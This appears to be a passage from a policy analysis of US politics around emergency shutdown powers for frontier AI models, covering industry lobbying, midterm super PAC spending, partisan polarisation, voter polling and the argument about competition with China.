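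The subjects of the lobbying are only slightly more informative than the totals. In the third quarter Anthropic listed AI provisions in a child safety bill, export controls, data centres' electricity costs and Trump's order renaming AI "superintelligence". OpenAI's subjects included copyright, cybersecurity assessments and oversight of AI safety, according to UA.News' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia spent record sums on lobbying in the US*. Neither summary mentions the AI Kill Switch Act. OpenAI could have discussed the bill under safety oversight, but that heading doesn't show what the company asked for.

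### The 2026 elections

Companies and their executives also spent heavily on the midterms through super PACs, political committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums if they don't coordinate with candidates. The two largest networks of AI-focused super PACs were Leading the Future, which favors light national regulation, and Public First, which favors stricter rules.

Leading the Future's main backers include Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president. In April the network announced that it and its affiliates had raised more than $140 million, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). But in June an NPR report carried by WYSU (2026) put the amount raised at more than $75 million. The larger figure probably included money that donors had promised but not yet paid.

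Two former members of Congress, Democrat Brad Carson and Republican Chris Stewart, founded Public First in 2025. Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* reported that the network's main organisation had raised $80 million, half of it from Anthropic. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave another $1 million to the network's super PAC, and employees of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI together gave more than $2 million, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026).

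A smaller group, Guardrails Alliance, started in June to oppose Leading the Future. Its backers include union members and AI safety researchers, according to the Arizona Capitol Times (2026). The table uses post-election figures from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* for the two large networks and from UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost* for Guardrails Alliance.

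| Network | Reported spending | Results |
|---|---|---|
| **Leading the Future** | At least $54 million | 41 of its 48 congressional candidates won, with two races still uncalled |
| **Public First** | More than $63 million, by its own count | 10 of its 17 congressional candidates won |
| **Guardrails Alliance** | More than $1 million against two House candidates, and $300,000 for another | Both opponents lost, and the candidate it supported won |

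Meta has its own super PAC, the American Technology Excellence Project, which aims in part to counter state AI regulation, according to *Pro-AI super PAC launches first candidate ads* (Gold, 2025). NDTV Profit's tally does not include this PAC. A fight over state laws also has little direct bearing on a federal shutdown power.

Leading the Future mostly backed candidates who were likely to win anyway, which makes its success rate look impressive. Most of those it backed in competitive races lost, according to the Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For 'Leading The Future'*. The most expensive loss was that of Senator Darline Graham, a South Carolina Republican, on whom one of the network's committees and a closely linked super PAC spent a combined $4.8 million. Public First also backed losing candidates, including several Republicans.

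The networks fought each other most directly in a Democratic primary in Manhattan. Leading the Future's main target was Alex Bores, a state assemblyman who wrote New York's AI safety law. It spent $8 million against him, while groups on the other side spent $19 million supporting him, according to Fortune (2026). He lost on 23 June to Micah Lasher, who had co-sponsored the same law. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, an advocacy group, argued in Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) that Bores had been polling in single digits before the attacks made him famous.

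Sacha Haworth, who runs the Tech Oversight Project, thinks Leading the Future meant to frighten members of Congress away from AI safety. If so, its expensive campaign was an ambiguous warning. A month after Bores lost, Lieu and Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, and Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act the same day. Alex Jacquez, a former Biden adviser, predicted in a syndicated report carried by NDTV Profit that members would fear voters on this issue much more than pro-AI spending. He works for a progressive advocacy group and has a reason to say this, but the exit polls give him some support. Two-thirds of voters said AI would do society more harm than good.

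The election money also had little to do with emergency powers. The Manhattan race was largely about a state law. Gold reported that one of Leading the Future's first two ads, for a Texas Republican, praised investment in American technology and didn't mention AI directly.

On the other side, Carson, who leads Public First and is president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, has publicly supported the AI Kill Switch Act. He called the bill "an important step", according to Nextgov's *Lawmakers introduce bill mandating kill switches for AI models*, but his statement was about the off-switch and did not directly address who should be able to order its use. Still, a supporter of the bill led the network that spent more in the midterms. That makes it hard to accept the claim by Brendan Steinhauser of Alliance for Secure AI Action, reported by Infobae, that all the money is on the side of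 no regulation.

### What companies have said about the shutdown power

OpenAI, Google, Meta and Microsoft do not appear to have taken a public position on the emergency power in either House bill. Anthropic supports a similar power in principle but does not appear to have endorsed either bill's version.

The AI Policy Network, an advocacy group, also backed the AI Kill Switch Act in July, according to Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026), which quoted no company. Anthropic did not immediately respond to a request for comment, according to Mandiner's *Kikapcsolási jogot adnának az amerikai kormánynak a mesterséges intelligencia fölött* (2026). But a month earlier, its co-founder Jack Clark had told the BBC that the company wanted more government involvement in overseeing AI, which he compared to being able to take a foot off the accelerator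 and press the brake.

The FRONTIER Act drew a wider response. In *What They're Saying*, Lori Trahan's office collected praise from nine organisations, none of them an AI developer. Only one, the Alliance for a Better Future, welcomed the bill's "meaningful emergency response authority". Most of the others discussed audits, reporting or preemption.

Trade groups have been polite or have concentrated on other parts of the bill. TechNet, which represents technology executives, welcomed "the continued evolution of the conversation" and said nothing about emergency orders. The Computer & Communications Industry Association wants one national rulebook in place of differing state laws. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that the association was not among the nine organisations Trahan's office quoted. Its absence shows at most a lack of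 enthusiasm.

The most relevant trade-group objection is to an Illinois bill on AI audits. NetChoice (2026), which lobbies for internet companies, opposed the bill partly because companies could not interpret terms such as "meaningful human oversight". The FRONTIER Act uses the same phrase in its definition of catastrophic risk, which the commerce secretary would have to apply before suspending a model. NetChoice's testimony was about audits, but it could easily make the same complaint about the emergency power. The complaint would be more serious there because a company could lose its product over a disputed definition.

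The companies may be silent because neither bill has had a markup, so they see no need to take a side yet. They may also have wanted to avoid the embarrassment of publicly opposing an off-switch soon after the Hugging Face breach, especially OpenAI, when they could object privately. Anthropic's silence is harder to explain. It endorsed SB 53 and has asked for a statutory process to block unsafe deployments, so it would seem likely to support at least one of these bills. It may dislike particular provisions, such as the AI Kill Switch Act's lack of a time limit on orders, but it does not seem to have said so.

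Companies were more outspoken about regulation in general. On 9 September OpenAI called for mandatory national AI safety rules, Reuters reported. Three days later, in an essay titled "We Must Pace the Frontier", Amodei urged the industry to develop more capable models more slowly. OpenAI's Sam Altman, Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis and Musk all agreed with him, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). Amodei proposed placing outside evaluators inside companies, coordinating the pace of development across the industry and cooperating with other countries, but not government shutdown orders. A company can sincerely want slower development and still not want a cabinet secretary to have the power to take its product offline.

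Earlier, in July, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", warning that AI was developing faster than people's ability to understand or control it. 5 Calls cites the letter in support of the bill on *Support the AI Kill Switch Act*, a page that helps people lobby Congress. The signatories' concern fits the case for a shutdown power, but signing the letter is not an endorsement of H.R. 9917.

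OpenAI shows that a company may not have a single position on regulation. While the company was asking for mandatory rules, its president, Greg Brockman, was a major funder of Leading the Future, the network fighting strict ones. Brockman gave the network $25 million but backed out of giving another $25 million after OpenAI employees objected strongly to its role in the Bores race, according to NDTV Profit. Some other OpenAI employees had given money to the opposing side.

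### Blocking a bill and shaping it

Industry can influence legislation by stopping a bill or changing its contents. Stopping a bill is easier, because opponents need to win at only one veto point, and it leaves less evidence. If a lobbyist had privately persuaded a committee chair not to schedule the AI Kill Switch Act, the public record would look much as it does now. The lack of recorded opposition therefore doesn't rule out a successful campaign against the bill.

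Even so, such a campaign would explain little, since a bill introduced in July could well still be in committee without one. Before 2026, there was no federal bill with an emergency power over frontier models for companies to oppose. Fear of the industry might be why no member of Congress introduced the Center for AI Policy's 2024 draft, but a small advocacy group's model bill could easily fail to find a sponsor without any lobbying against it.

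Changes to a bill are easier to trace, and the federal drafts have not moved in the direction this explanation predicts. According to Trahan's office, the sponsors of the FRONTIER Act spent seven weeks revising the draft before introducing it. They narrowed its preemption of state law and strengthened its audit and reporting provisions. Daniel Parshall of the Canary Institute for AI Policy, one of the bill's supporters, said they had added "new teeth". Trahan's November outline would let states keep stricter laws, which takes the bill further from what the trade groups want. There is no sign that she has weakened the emergency power.

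Some of the loudest critics of the June draft wanted more regulation and objected to the draft's preemption of state law. The leaders of two unions called the draft "a giveaway to the AI industry", and Haworth objected that it would replace state protections with a federal ceiling, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. A bill with a shutdown power can therefore lose support among people who want the government to be much tougher on AI companies.

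Industry may have had more success in steering the government towards voluntary commitments. The White House accord is much easier for companies to accept than an emergency order, and those that have signed it can argue that Congress should wait to see whether it works. The accord more plausibly reflects industry influence than anything in the text of the House bills does, although Trump needed little persuading to prefer voluntary measures.

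Industry opposition probably explains a good deal of why Congress has been slow to regulate frontier models, but much less of why it has not created a shutdown power. The off-switch requirement in SB 1047 met real resistance, especially from open-weight developers, but it was still in the bill when the legislature passed it. There is no comparable record of companies fighting a shutdown power at the federal level, though that could change once a committee schedules a markup. Leading the Future's spokesman, Jesse Hunt, has already reminded advocates that "AI regulation cannot pass without 60 votes in the Senate", and his side needs only 41 senators to hold up a bill.

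The Korea Times' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) describes President Trump as leading the opposition in September to calls for AI oversight from Amodei, Altman and Musk, with the House speaker, Mike Johnson, largely deferring to him. This suggests that Washington doesn't simply do what AI companies ask, but the executives who spoke up were only part of the industry. Republican leaders who ignored Amodei may still have been listening to investors, since Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, the founders of Andreessen Horowitz, contributed $116 million in the midterms, mainly to Republicans, according to Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler in *Dems made Big Tech a foil — and they couldn’t stop winning*.

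## How AI safety became a partisan question in 2024–2025, and what has shifted since

Another explanation for the missing shutdown power is that AI safety became a partisan issue. When that happens, people start to treat a position on the issue as a sign of which side someone is on, even though the issue itself hasn't changed. A legislator who supports a policy associated with the other party then loses standing with their own, whatever the policy's merits.

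Once an issue has become partisan, a proposal's name and author can matter more than its cost, so the same programme may be acceptable under a new name or a new president. In an ordinary disagreement about regulation, a Republican who thinks that licensing AI models would cost more than it is worth should object just as much when another Republican proposes it, and might change their mind if licences became cheaper.

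Presidents often cause this kind of split. The political scientist Frances Lee found in *Beyond Ideology* (2009) that senators divided more along party lines over an issue once a president had put it on his agenda, even when the issue had little to do with ideology.

### From the 2023 hearings to the 2024 platform

In 2023 members of both parties worked together on AI safety. Blumenthal and Hawley led hearings in a Senate Judiciary subcommittee, and at the first, in May, Altman asked Congress to create an agency to license powerful models. From September to December Chuck Schumer, then the Democratic majority leader, ran nine closed forums with Republican senators Mike Rounds and Todd Young and fellow Democrat Martin Heinrich. Schumer said every guest at the first forum raised a hand when he asked whether government had a role in regulating AI.

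At this stage, senators used "safety" to cover bioweapons and runaway systems, but also deepfakes, lost jobs and harm to children. Agreement was easier because the term was so broad and because nobody had to vote on anything. The forums led to a roadmap in May 2024 that recommended at least $32 billion a year for AI research but proposed few binding rules.

President Biden signed his executive order on AI on 30 October 2023, while the forums were still under way. With it, official AI safety policy covered both catastrophic risks and civil rights. The order used the Defense Production Act to require developers of the most powerful models to share safety-test results with the government. Defense One (2024) reported that it had also led to a rule against discrimination by AI systems in health programmes, and to guidance on how agencies use AI in areas such as government benefits.

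Trump was soon telling campaign audiences that he would scrap the order, and Republicans put the promise in their platform in July 2024. They complained that the order imposed "Radical Leftwing ideas" and called for AI development based on "Free Speech and Human Flourishing," according to Fortune (2024). The platform did not mention safety tests or the order's provisions on bioweapons.

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, argued in the institute's *Trump pledges to ax Biden's AI executive order* that Biden's long, unilateral order on AI had politicised the issue and derailed bipartisan work in Congress. Lee's findings give this some support, and the order probably made AI safety easier for Republicans to attack. But senators from both parties kept working together on it. Republican John Thune and Democrat Amy Klobuchar introduced an AI safety bill about two weeks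 after the order, and Romney's group proposed its review office more than a year after it.

### What "safety" came to mean in 2025

Trump revoked Biden's AI order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. Three days later he signed a short replacement, "Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence", which called for AI systems "free from ideological bias or engineered social agendas". Its statement of policy listed human flourishing, economic competitiveness and national security as goals, but not safety, and the order treated the old safety rules as one of the barriers to remove. Trump did not sign a fuller order on AI until June 2026 (Associated Press, *Trump dismisses new AI guardrails, says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'*, 2026).

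Vice President JD Vance went further on 11 February 2025, at an AI summit in Paris. The first summit in the series, held in Britain in 2023, had been about safety, and Vance told the audience he had not come to talk about that. He said that nobody would win the future by "hand-wringing about safety". He also said that when a large incumbent asks for safety regulation, governments should check whether the public or the incumbent would benefit.

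The Biden administration set up the AI Safety Institute inside the Commerce Department to test models. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, saying that people had used censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security". His remark made safety sound like a cover for controlling speech. But the center was still supposed to test models for cyber, biological and chemical weapons risks, so much of the institute's work continued under the new name.

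On 23 July 2025 Trump signed an order against "woke AI" that required federal agencies to buy only language models that met standards of truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. The order singled out diversity, equity and inclusion as a threat to reliable AI. The same day, the administration published its AI Action Plan, which called for evaluating frontier models for national security risks. Trump's officials evidently still worried about dangerous capabilities, but they usually discussed them as national security issues.

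In October 2025, after Anthropic's Jack Clark published an essay about his fears of AI, Trump's AI adviser David Sacks accused the company of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture usually means that an industry controls its regulator, but Sacks meant that Anthropic wanted rules that it could afford to follow and start-ups could not. He has also attacked a "Doomer Industrial Complex" that includes former Biden officials, according to *I am the Hoax Buster* (Basu, 2026).

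The capture argument is a serious objection to some AI rules, because audits and paperwork burden small companies more than large ones. It is much less convincing against a shutdown power. The AI Kill Switch Act does not cover small companies, and a large company that lobbied for the power would be among its first possible targets.

### Republicans who kept working on safety

Hawley introduced his bill with Blumenthal in September 2025, after most of these events, and Moran and Obernolte backed bills with emergency powers in July 2026. None of the three Republicans seems to have seen AI safety as a Democratic cause. Obernolte also publicly pressed Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology adviser, at a House hearing in January 2026 on what limits the administration wanted Congress to set, according to Roll Call's *White House holds back on national AI framework specifics* (2026).

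Obernolte's party does not appear to have punished him for it. Other parts of his AI package cleared the Republican-led House Science Committee in July. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that Obernolte hoped for a hearing on the FRONTIER Act in November.

The cosponsors of the AI Kill Switch Act are better evidence for the partisan explanation. Only two of the twelve in late October were Republicans. Congress allows one sponsor per bill and counts the rest as cosponsors, so one of the two is presumably Moran. That means he and Lieu had probably recruited only one other Republican in three months. We can't tell from the numbers how many Republicans stayed away for fear of crossing Trump, since some may dislike the bill's details or object to Lieu because he is a prominent Democrat.

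### Utah's HB 286

The clearest conflict between the White House and a Republican legislator was over Utah's HB 286, which state representative Doug Fiefia, a former Google employee, introduced for the 2026 session. The bill covered developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations and placed its heaviest duties on those with annual revenue of at least $500 million. These companies would have had to publish safety plans and report safety incidents to a state office within 15 days. Those with popular chatbots that children might use would also have needed child protection plans. The bill would have let whistleblowers sue, but it contained no shutdown power.

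A Utah House committee approved HB 286 without dissent. The White House then wrote to the state Senate's Republican majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it "unfixable", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The bill died in the Senate. Broadband Breakfast dates the letter to 12 February, while Mintz's *White House AI Policy Update* (2026) gives 15 February.

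The one-line letter did not explain what was wrong with the bill. Fiefia told NPR for *Trump wants a deadlocked Congress to move on AI* (2026) that the administration had also described the bill as contrary to its AI agenda. A White House official replied that the White House had never told a state it could not protect children, but did not address the letter. That month, the White House also contacted Florida's House speaker about opposing an AI bill from Governor Ron DeSantis, another Republican.

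By calling Utah's HB 286 unfixable, the White House suggested that no amendment would make the bill acceptable, even though it came from a Republican in a heavily Republican state. The administration may have opposed AI safety rules in general, or it may have objected mainly to a state writing them, since it wanted Congress to replace state AI laws with a single national framework. The Utah case doesn't show which objection mattered more.

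Although Fiefia had defied White House opposition to his best-known bill, he beat a sitting Republican state senator in a primary on 23 June, by 69.5% to 30.5%, and won the seat in November. Voters may have chosen him for reasons unrelated to the bill. Republican legislators in Pennsylvania and Texas also told NPR that they would keep working on AI laws. One of them, the Texas senator Angela Paxton, compared having no regulation to "the wild west".

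### What voters in each party want

The gap between Democratic and Republican voters on AI depends heavily on what pollsters ask. It is widest on regulation in general, as in the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *AI Topline* (2026) and the survey in Reuters' *Most US voters say Trump, Congress don't take AI risks seriously*. In *Poll finds bipartisan agreement on a key issue* (2025), Eichen, Theodoridis and colleagues at the University of Massachusetts reported a narrower gap over strict regulation.

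Republicans and Democrats nearly agree when pollsters describe a particular safeguard. RCR Wireless' *UMD survey finds bipartisan support for AI regulation* (2025), which describes a University of Maryland survey, and the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) both report this result. Fox News' *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (2026) also reports a small partisan gap on a question about priorities.

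| Date | Position | Democrats | Republicans | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **April 2025** | Government should strictly regulate AI | 66% | 54% | Eichen and colleagues |
| **August 2025** | Government should certify AI systems | 81% | 84% | RCR Wireless |
| **February–March 2026** | Government has done too little to regulate AI | 77% | 53% | Annenberg Public Policy Center |
| **May 2026** | Protecting the public matters more than promoting innovation | 83% | 77% | Fox News |
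| **June 2026** | The most powerful systems should have a guaranteed off switch | 88% | 83% | AI Policy Institute |
| **October 2026** | Government should regulate AI more strictly | 80% | 61% | Reuters |

Eichen and colleagues also report that party made no significant difference to views on regulation once they accounted for ideology, age, income and other characteristics. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because party and ideology overlap so much in the United States that removing the effect of one removes much of the other.

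No pollster appears to have asked voters whether a government official should be able to order a shutdown. Lieu and Moran cite an off-switch poll by the AI Policy Institute, which favours regulation. The poll asked people to agree or disagree with a statement, a format that tends to produce agreement. The institute had asked a more relevant question in January 2025, about a package of safety requirements under which a government board would have to approve advanced models before release. In both parties, 74% were in favour, according to Transformer's *Americans overwhelmingly support AI safety mandates, new poll finds*. Voters who would let officials block a model's release might well let them shut one down, although a shutdown would take away something people already used.

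The same January poll contains the best evidence that voters came to see AI safety as a partisan question. In that poll, 63% of Democrats but only 48% of Republicans said Congress should authorise the AI Safety Institute. When the AI Policy Institute asked in June 2026 about authorising the federal AI testing office, apparently the same body under Trump's management, 67% of Democrats and 66% of Republicans supported it. Republican support had risen by 18 points after Trump's officials took over the office and dropped "safety" from its name. The two polls used different samples and probably different wording, and many people in the first were unsure, so some of the change may have nothing to do with party. Still, if the issue had become partisan, Republican support should rise when a Republican administration takes over the office.

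Republican voters may have become less supportive of AI regulation in general. In January 2024, before the party adopted its platform, 75% of them told the AI Policy Institute that the government should do more to regulate AI, according to Public Citizen. Two years later, 53% of Republicans in the Annenberg survey said the government had done too little. The wording and the pollsters again differ, but the lower figure is consistent with a decline in support.

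Neither party has a strong reputation on AI. About four in ten Americans trust neither party on the issue, and only about half of each party's supporters think their side would handle it better, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). Party loyalties are much less settled on AI than on guns or abortion, and a Republican member of Congress who supported an emergency power would probably face little backlash from voters.

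### The White House and party leaders in late 2026

The White House does not appear to have taken a public position on the AI Kill Switch Act or the FRONTIER Act. On the day members introduced them, an official said only that Kratsios had been briefed on OpenAI's disclosure and was monitoring the situation, according to Reuters' *White House monitors OpenAI's 'rogue' AI incident, lawmakers propose 'kill switch'* (2026). Presidents usually issue a formal statement on a bill only when it is close to a floor vote, so the silence could mean little.

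Trump has been much less reserved about AI safety in general. On 14 September, two days after Amodei called for slower development, he posted that the only guardrail AI needed was "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". He also argued that only China would gain from limits on AI. He called the idea of AI destroying humanity a hoax, likened it to the Russia investigation and his impeachments, and accused Democrats of stoking the panic. Basu describes this as the "partisan grammar" that Trump's movement has used for a decade. Safety had gone from being called a barrier to innovation to being called part of a plot against Trump.

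Trump came closest to discussing a shutdown power in another post that day, quoted in The Western Journal's *Trump Goes Nuclear on Truth Social* (2026). "We already have tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power over these companies!" he wrote, boasting that his administration had already stopped Anthropic from doing bad things. He therefore does not object to the government stopping an AI company, and his Commerce Department did something close to that in June, but he seems to object to Congress setting the terms. If so, he would have a particular reason to dislike the FRONTIER Act, which would make its own procedure the only way to restrict a model over an imminent catastrophic risk.

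Vance was milder but repeated the suspicion he had voiced in Paris. He told reporters that frontier companies begging the government to regulate them felt to him "like a bit of a Trojan horse", the Associated Press reported. When Reuters asked in October about Trump's handling of AI, a White House official pointed to a new task force that would keep America in the lead.

Republican leaders in Congress did not all follow the president's line. Speaker Johnson said on 13 September that Congress should not rush AI legislation, but WLRN reported that Thune, by then the Senate majority leader, was working with Klobuchar and the Texas Republican Ted Cruz to revise the 2023 bill. Those talks probably produced the September draft, which included a power to block unsafe models. If so, Thune was helping to negotiate such a power in the month that Trump called the danger a hoax. Outside Congress, Trump's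 ally Steve Bannon has also called for federal action.

Democratic leaders have been slower to make AI safety a party cause than Trump's accusations suggest. In December 2025, House Democratic leader Hakeem Jeffries avoided taking a position on a Republican effort to block state AI laws, saying the matter had not reached the leadership, according to Common Dreams' *Majority of Democrats, Independents Want Leaders to Fight GOP Attacks* (2025). Lieu's election as caucus chair puts a supporter of the shutdown power in the leadership, but his colleagues may not have chosen him because of that bill.

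The main division is therefore within the Republican Party. Trump, Vance and Sacks are on one side, with Johnson usually close to them. A minority of Republican legislators, whose views on particular safeguards are closer to those of Republican voters, are on the other. Most congressional Republicans have not publicly backed an emergency power, and some may be glad that Trump spares them the choice, so this is not simply a dispute between Congress and the president.

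The partisan turn helps explain why Lieu and Moran have found so few Republican cosponsors, but not why nobody introduced a bill with a shutdown power in 2023, when the parties were cooperating and Democrats held both the Senate and the White House. Hawley and Blumenthal could have included such a power in their framework that year with little political risk, but they proposed licences instead.

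## The argument that emergency powers would lose the race with China

When Trump wrote in September that only China would gain from limits on AI, he was using an argument that Washington has heard for several years. Applied to emergency authority, it has four premises and a conclusion:

1. The United States and China are competing for a decisive lead in AI, one large enough to bring lasting military or economic dominance.
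2. The American lead is so small that domestic rules could cost the country that lead.
3. An emergency power would slow American developers, either when an official used it or because nobody could predict when one would.
4. China would not accept a similar restraint.
5. Congress should therefore not create the power.

Politicians and executives usually make only part of this argument. In its July 2025 AI Action Plan, "Winning the Race", the administration called technological dominance a national security imperative and promised to remove onerous regulation. At a hearing on the AI race two months earlier, Ted Cruz, who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, said the United States should beat China by out-innovating it, not by burdening developers with European-style rules. Sam Altman testified that American models were ahead, but not by a huge amount of time. When Cruz asked him about requiring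 government approval before release, Altman said it would be "disastrous".

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute has applied the argument to the AI Kill Switch Act. In Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI*, he said that "American law does not govern Chinese systems" and warned that the bill could put American developers at a disadvantage. Cruz and Altman, by contrast, were discussing approval before release, not orders to stop a model after something has gone wrong.

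### Whether the race has a winner

Many people who want tougher rules agree that the United States and China are racing. Brian Mast, the Florida Republican who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, was arguing for limits on chip sales when he told colleagues in January that "we are in an AI arms race", according to Axios' *Bill to curb chip sales to China advances out of committee* (2026). Moran, who co-wrote the AI Kill Switch Act, said when he introduced it that AI "is going to keep advancing, and it should", Roll Call reported.

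Dario Amodei also accepts the premise but draws a different conclusion. In the September essay that urged companies to slow down, he wrote that if democracies slowed by more than their lead, Chinese projects would pull ahead. On this view, democracies should widen their lead by denying China chips, then use some of it to make time for safety work.

It is less clear that anyone can turn a lead into lasting dominance. The best argument that a company could is that AI models increasingly help to build their successors, so a company six months ahead might extend its lead. But so far the rankings have been unstable. Kimi K3, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, ranked third in the world in July and ninth by mid-September, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026). Companies also learn from one another's models through distillation,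 which is training one model on another's outputs. On 8 September the FBI, the National Security Agency and CISA accused Chinese developers of aggressively distilling American models. Copying makes a lead harder to keep, but it also makes a short pause less likely to decide the race.

At Cruz's hearing, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, described a different race, in which countries compete to have the rest of the world adopt their technology most widely. An emergency power could matter more in that race, because foreign customers might hesitate to rely on a model that Washington can switch off. But they have had reason to worry since June, when the Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's models specifically for foreigners. A statute that applied to dangerous models regardless of who used them might well worry these customers less.

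### How far ahead American models are

Most recent estimates put the best Chinese models three to nine months behind the frontier. Mozilla estimated in September that open-weight models, many of them Chinese, were three to six months behind, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. The article suggests that tighter chip rules and better defences against distillation could widen the gap to nine months. It also cites a report by the research organisation Epoch AI that put GLM 5.3, a leading Chinese model, six to seven months behind Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. Anthropic's newer Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 on an index from the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis, while the best Chinese model scored 47.

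Bloomberg Intelligence found a much smaller gap. After the September launch of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, its analyst Robert Lea calculated that the best Chinese model trailed by only 3% on the LiveBench tests, scoring 81.1 against 83.4. The gap had been 15% earlier in the year, Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%* reported. But a few points on one benchmark can represent months of work, and a model can do well on one set of tests and badly on another. Estimates in months are more useful here because they can be compared with the delay an emergency order would cause.

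The FRONTIER Act would allow a provisional order of up to 45 days. If a 45-day order stopped all American work on frontier models, it would use up about a quarter of a six-month lead. A 90-day final order immediately after it would bring the total to about three-quarters. But an order would apply to only one developer and its affiliates, and the country's lead depends on whichever American company is ahead. If the government stopped OpenAI's work for six weeks, Anthropic and Google would continue theirs.

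The AI Kill Switch Act sets no time limit, which makes its worst case harder to estimate. However, none of the orders it lists mentions training, so the company could presumably keep working on its next model.

The closest thing to a real test of this argument is the June episode, in which Anthropic's Fable 5 was unavailable to customers for about two and a half weeks. When Kimi K3 reached third place in July, Fable 5 was still one of the two models ahead of it. The suspension did not end the United States' lead, but a longer one, or one that stopped training, might have done more damage.

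Some people would probably make the same argument whatever the size of the gap. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Zilan Qian, a research scholar at GovAI who studies Chinese AI policy, describes asking people in Washington how far ahead the US would have to be before it could safely slow down. Nobody had a clear answer. Chinese models had lagged consistently for a year, but people still described China as catching up or even winning. Qian thinks "get ahead first" could become a permanent argument against regulating the speed of development. A defender of the race argument could fairly reply that a six-month lead is too small to relax about, but should then be able to say how large a lead would be enough.

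### What an emergency power would cost developers

A licensing system places a burden on every developer for every model, including the safe ones. When companies release new models every few months, a two-month review can be a serious handicap. An emergency power imposes very little of this burden, because it delays nothing until an official finds that the trigger has been met.

Thierer's main example is commercial drones. American regulators required years of approvals and paperwork, while China took a more permissive approach and came to dominate the market. This is a good reason to worry about licences for AI models, but a weaker argument against emergency orders, because what held American drone makers back was a standing burden rather than officials' power to ground a drone after a crash.

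The AI Kill Switch Act's standing duties, mainly the off-switch and incident reports, seem light for a company that runs a model on its own servers. In June, Anthropic disabled two models for every customer, even though no statute required it to keep an off-switch.

The best reply is that a power no official ever uses can still make it more expensive to raise money, because investors have to consider the chance that a future secretary will shut down a model for a bad reason. Thierer thinks the bill is "far more likely to be used in the wrong ways" than to stop a real emergency. Vague triggers, such as the AI Kill Switch Act's "loss-of-control scenario", increase the risk of misuse.

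This cost is probably small. Suppose investors expected a 2% chance each year of a 45-day order that cut off all of a company's revenue. The expected loss would be about 0.25% of a year's revenue, plus whatever the company lost from customers who never came back. That would deter few investors from a company whose revenue was growing quickly. The chance of an order could be much higher under an administration that wanted to punish a particular company.

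Investors have to price in the risk even without a statute, since the Commerce Department could send another letter like the one in June. The FRONTIER Act might reduce this uncertainty, because its procedure would replace such letters where the government feared an imminent catastrophe. The AI Kill Switch Act would leave export law available and add another route. Under either bill, investors would also have to consider misuse of the models. If criminals used an American model in a major attack, its developer could lose customers and face lawsuits, and a quick shutdown might limit both.

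The race argument is a serious objection to the pause in Sanders's bill, which would stop advanced development across the whole American industry while Chinese companies continued. It has some force against slow approval systems, and perhaps against the FRONTIER Act's audits if they delayed releases. It has little force against a temporary order to one company after an incident, unless officials issued such orders often or left them in place for months.

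### Whether China would restrain its own developers

China already has a limited version of this power. Its Interim Measures for generative AI services, in force since August 2023, require a company to stop its service from producing illegal content and report the problem to the authorities. If the company refuses to correct a violation, or the violation is serious, regulators can order it to suspend the service. Companies whose services could influence public opinion must also undergo a security assessment and register their algorithms. These requirements are a heavier ongoing burden than anything in the AI Kill Switch Act.

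China's government has also begun to plan for AI emergencies. Its national emergency response plan, revised in early 2025, includes AI security among the risks officials should prepare for.

These measures don't show that Beijing would stop a frontier model that had escaped its developer's control. The 2023 rules mostly govern what a chatbot may say to the public, and political censorship is one of their main purposes. They do not cover a model that a company has developed but not offered to the public, so they would not have applied to an incident like the Hugging Face breach, in which one of the models was unreleased. But Chinese officials can often get what they want without a formal order. When they told technology companies earlier this year to pause orders of Nvidia's H200 chips, the companies held back, according to The Next Web's *US clears H200 sales to 10 Chinese firms*. A government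 with that much influence could presumably stop a model quickly if it wanted to.

Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in Beijing in May to start a dialogue on AI, the first official one between the United States and China in two years (Xiao, 2026, *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*). The two governments established it in September. The White House said the dialogue would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). The governments also promised a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Their statements, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), are nearly identical, but the American one calls the technology "super intelligence". Both commit the countries to exchange views on risks and benefits, but neither limits what a developer may do.

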